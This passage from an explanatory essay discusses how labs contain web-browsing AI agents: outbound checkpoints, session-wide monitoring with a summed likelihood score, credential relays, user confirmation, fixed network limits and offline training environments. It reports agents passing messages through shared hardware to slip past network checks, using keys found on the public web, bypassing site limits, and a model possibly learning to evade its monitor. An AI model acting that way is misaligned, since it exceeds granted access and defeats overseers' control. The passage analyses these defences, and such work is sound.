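The university case is the reverse. People presumably used the scientific tool every day without trouble, and only a flaw in its software let anyone run commands through it. The definition of a safe HTTP method has the same limitation, since it describes what the client asks for, not what the server does. A classifier can learn from past responses that an address submits an order or runs a search. It can't do this for a site it has never encountered, and a site's owner can change the software at any time.

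Outbound checkpoints also can't detect some effects. During OpenAI's security tests, agents found a way to exchange messages through shared hardware in the computers that ran them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This exchange involved no network request. Complete mediation requires every route to pass through the check, so designers first have to know that the route exists.

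### Reviewing the whole session

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now put more weight on monitoring whole sessions. A monitor of this kind can combine clues that are too weak to justify a block on their own. For the requests *r*₁ to *r*ₖ in a session, it could add up

*S* = Σ log [ P(*r*ᵢ | harmful) / P(*r*ᵢ | harmless) ]

and raise an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. Suppose each request is only 1.05 times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one. One such request means almost nothing. If the requests were independent, 200 of them would be about 17,000 times as likely in a harmful session. Real requests in a session resemble one another, so the combined evidence would be weaker than that, but it could still be strong.

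A simple count of requests would have been enough at the Department of Education, but only if it covered all the agents together. 1,000 agents that each sent 200 requests could look reasonable if each session were checked separately.

OpenAI uses a staged version of session review. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every training and inference job that used tools. Normally only a model's developer can inspect its internal activity, so a company that rents a model for its browsing agent would have to work from the text and network traffic.

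Session review takes computing power, requires storing very sensitive records, and can be slow. OpenAI discovered the incident with the borrowed keys ten days after it happened, according to Mediafax. That would be too late to stop a stolen password from being sent out. Before this summer, Anthropic mostly reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and did so afterwards.

The classifier that Anthropic announced on 31 August avoids the delay by working during the session and blocking an action before it runs. Anthropic built a modified version for training, because a model that learns from its failures might otherwise learn to evade the monitor. A smaller drawback of blocking, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that it limits what researchers can learn about what the model would have done next.

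Human reviewers can dismiss correct warnings as false alarms, as they sometimes did when Anthropic used automated monitors to look for flawed training environments. Reviewers of browsing sessions would probably do the same if most of their alarms were false, as most were in Snowflake's trial.

### Keeping secrets and powers away from the agent

An agent can't leak a key it doesn't have. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to keep API keys outside the test environment and to block every connection except the one to the model. For a browsing agent, a relay at the checkpoint could add the login details after the request leaves the sandbox.

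Someone has to build and maintain that relay for each kind of login, and it becomes a valuable target. An agent can still misuse the account through the relay, even though it can't copy the password. The relay also doesn't protect the name and email address in (e), which the agent needs to fill in the form. It would not have prevented the incident with the borrowed keys, since the agent found those on the public web.

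User confirmation addresses a different weakness, the lack of a record of what the user has permitted. The checkpoint has to enforce confirmation, because the model may not follow an instruction to ask for it. Confirming actions takes people's time and attention, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that their attention soon lapses. In unattended runs, there may be nobody to ask. Confirmation is best kept for a few actions with serious consequences, such as payments and form submissions.

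Fixed limits need no judgement at the time of the request. According to the InfoQ account mentioned earlier, Anthropic's containment approach gives them priority over classifiers for this reason. Anthropic accordingly blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. A fixed limit can stop an attack that no classifier has been trained to recognise, and a persuasive web page can't override it.

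But someone has to configure the limit correctly, and the incidents of 30 July began with a configuration error. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to verify the settings before every evaluation, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. Strict limits also prevent useful work, as AgentBouncer's results without its judge showed. Anthropic's wider security effort moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features for a time.

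### A stored web works for training

OpenAI has gone furthest in removing live access, by training its most advanced models in the offline environments described earlier. An agent there can submit a form or send 200,000 requests without harming any real website, so this approach protects public websites better than any classifier could.

In August, OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Full physical separation from the internet would cost even more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that research teams would have to be stationed at data centres around the world, and he doubts the extra security would be worth it.

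The offline environment also has to be fully cut off from the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's red-team agents, which search for weaknesses before an attacker can, found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions.

In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, the company says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a narrower claim than that no route exists. UA.News reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

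Anthropic has taken a similar step on a smaller scale by cutting live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Tribune adds that the restriction will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and that Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. OpenAI plans to keep its frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget, it has not said what those improvements would be.

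These restrictions apply to research. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* kept the same division, with sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for released products. A training task can use old pages because its answer only has to match the stored copy. If a stored page gives a room price from last spring, the grader can mark that price as correct, but a customer needs the current price.

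A shared store also can't contain pages that only the user can open, such as their email or an existing reservation. A product could still read some public pages from stored copies, which would keep those requests from reaching outside servers and so remove one way for data to leak. On the Lisbon errand, that might work for the hotel's photographs and booking terms. Requests (a) and (e) would still have to go to the real hotel.
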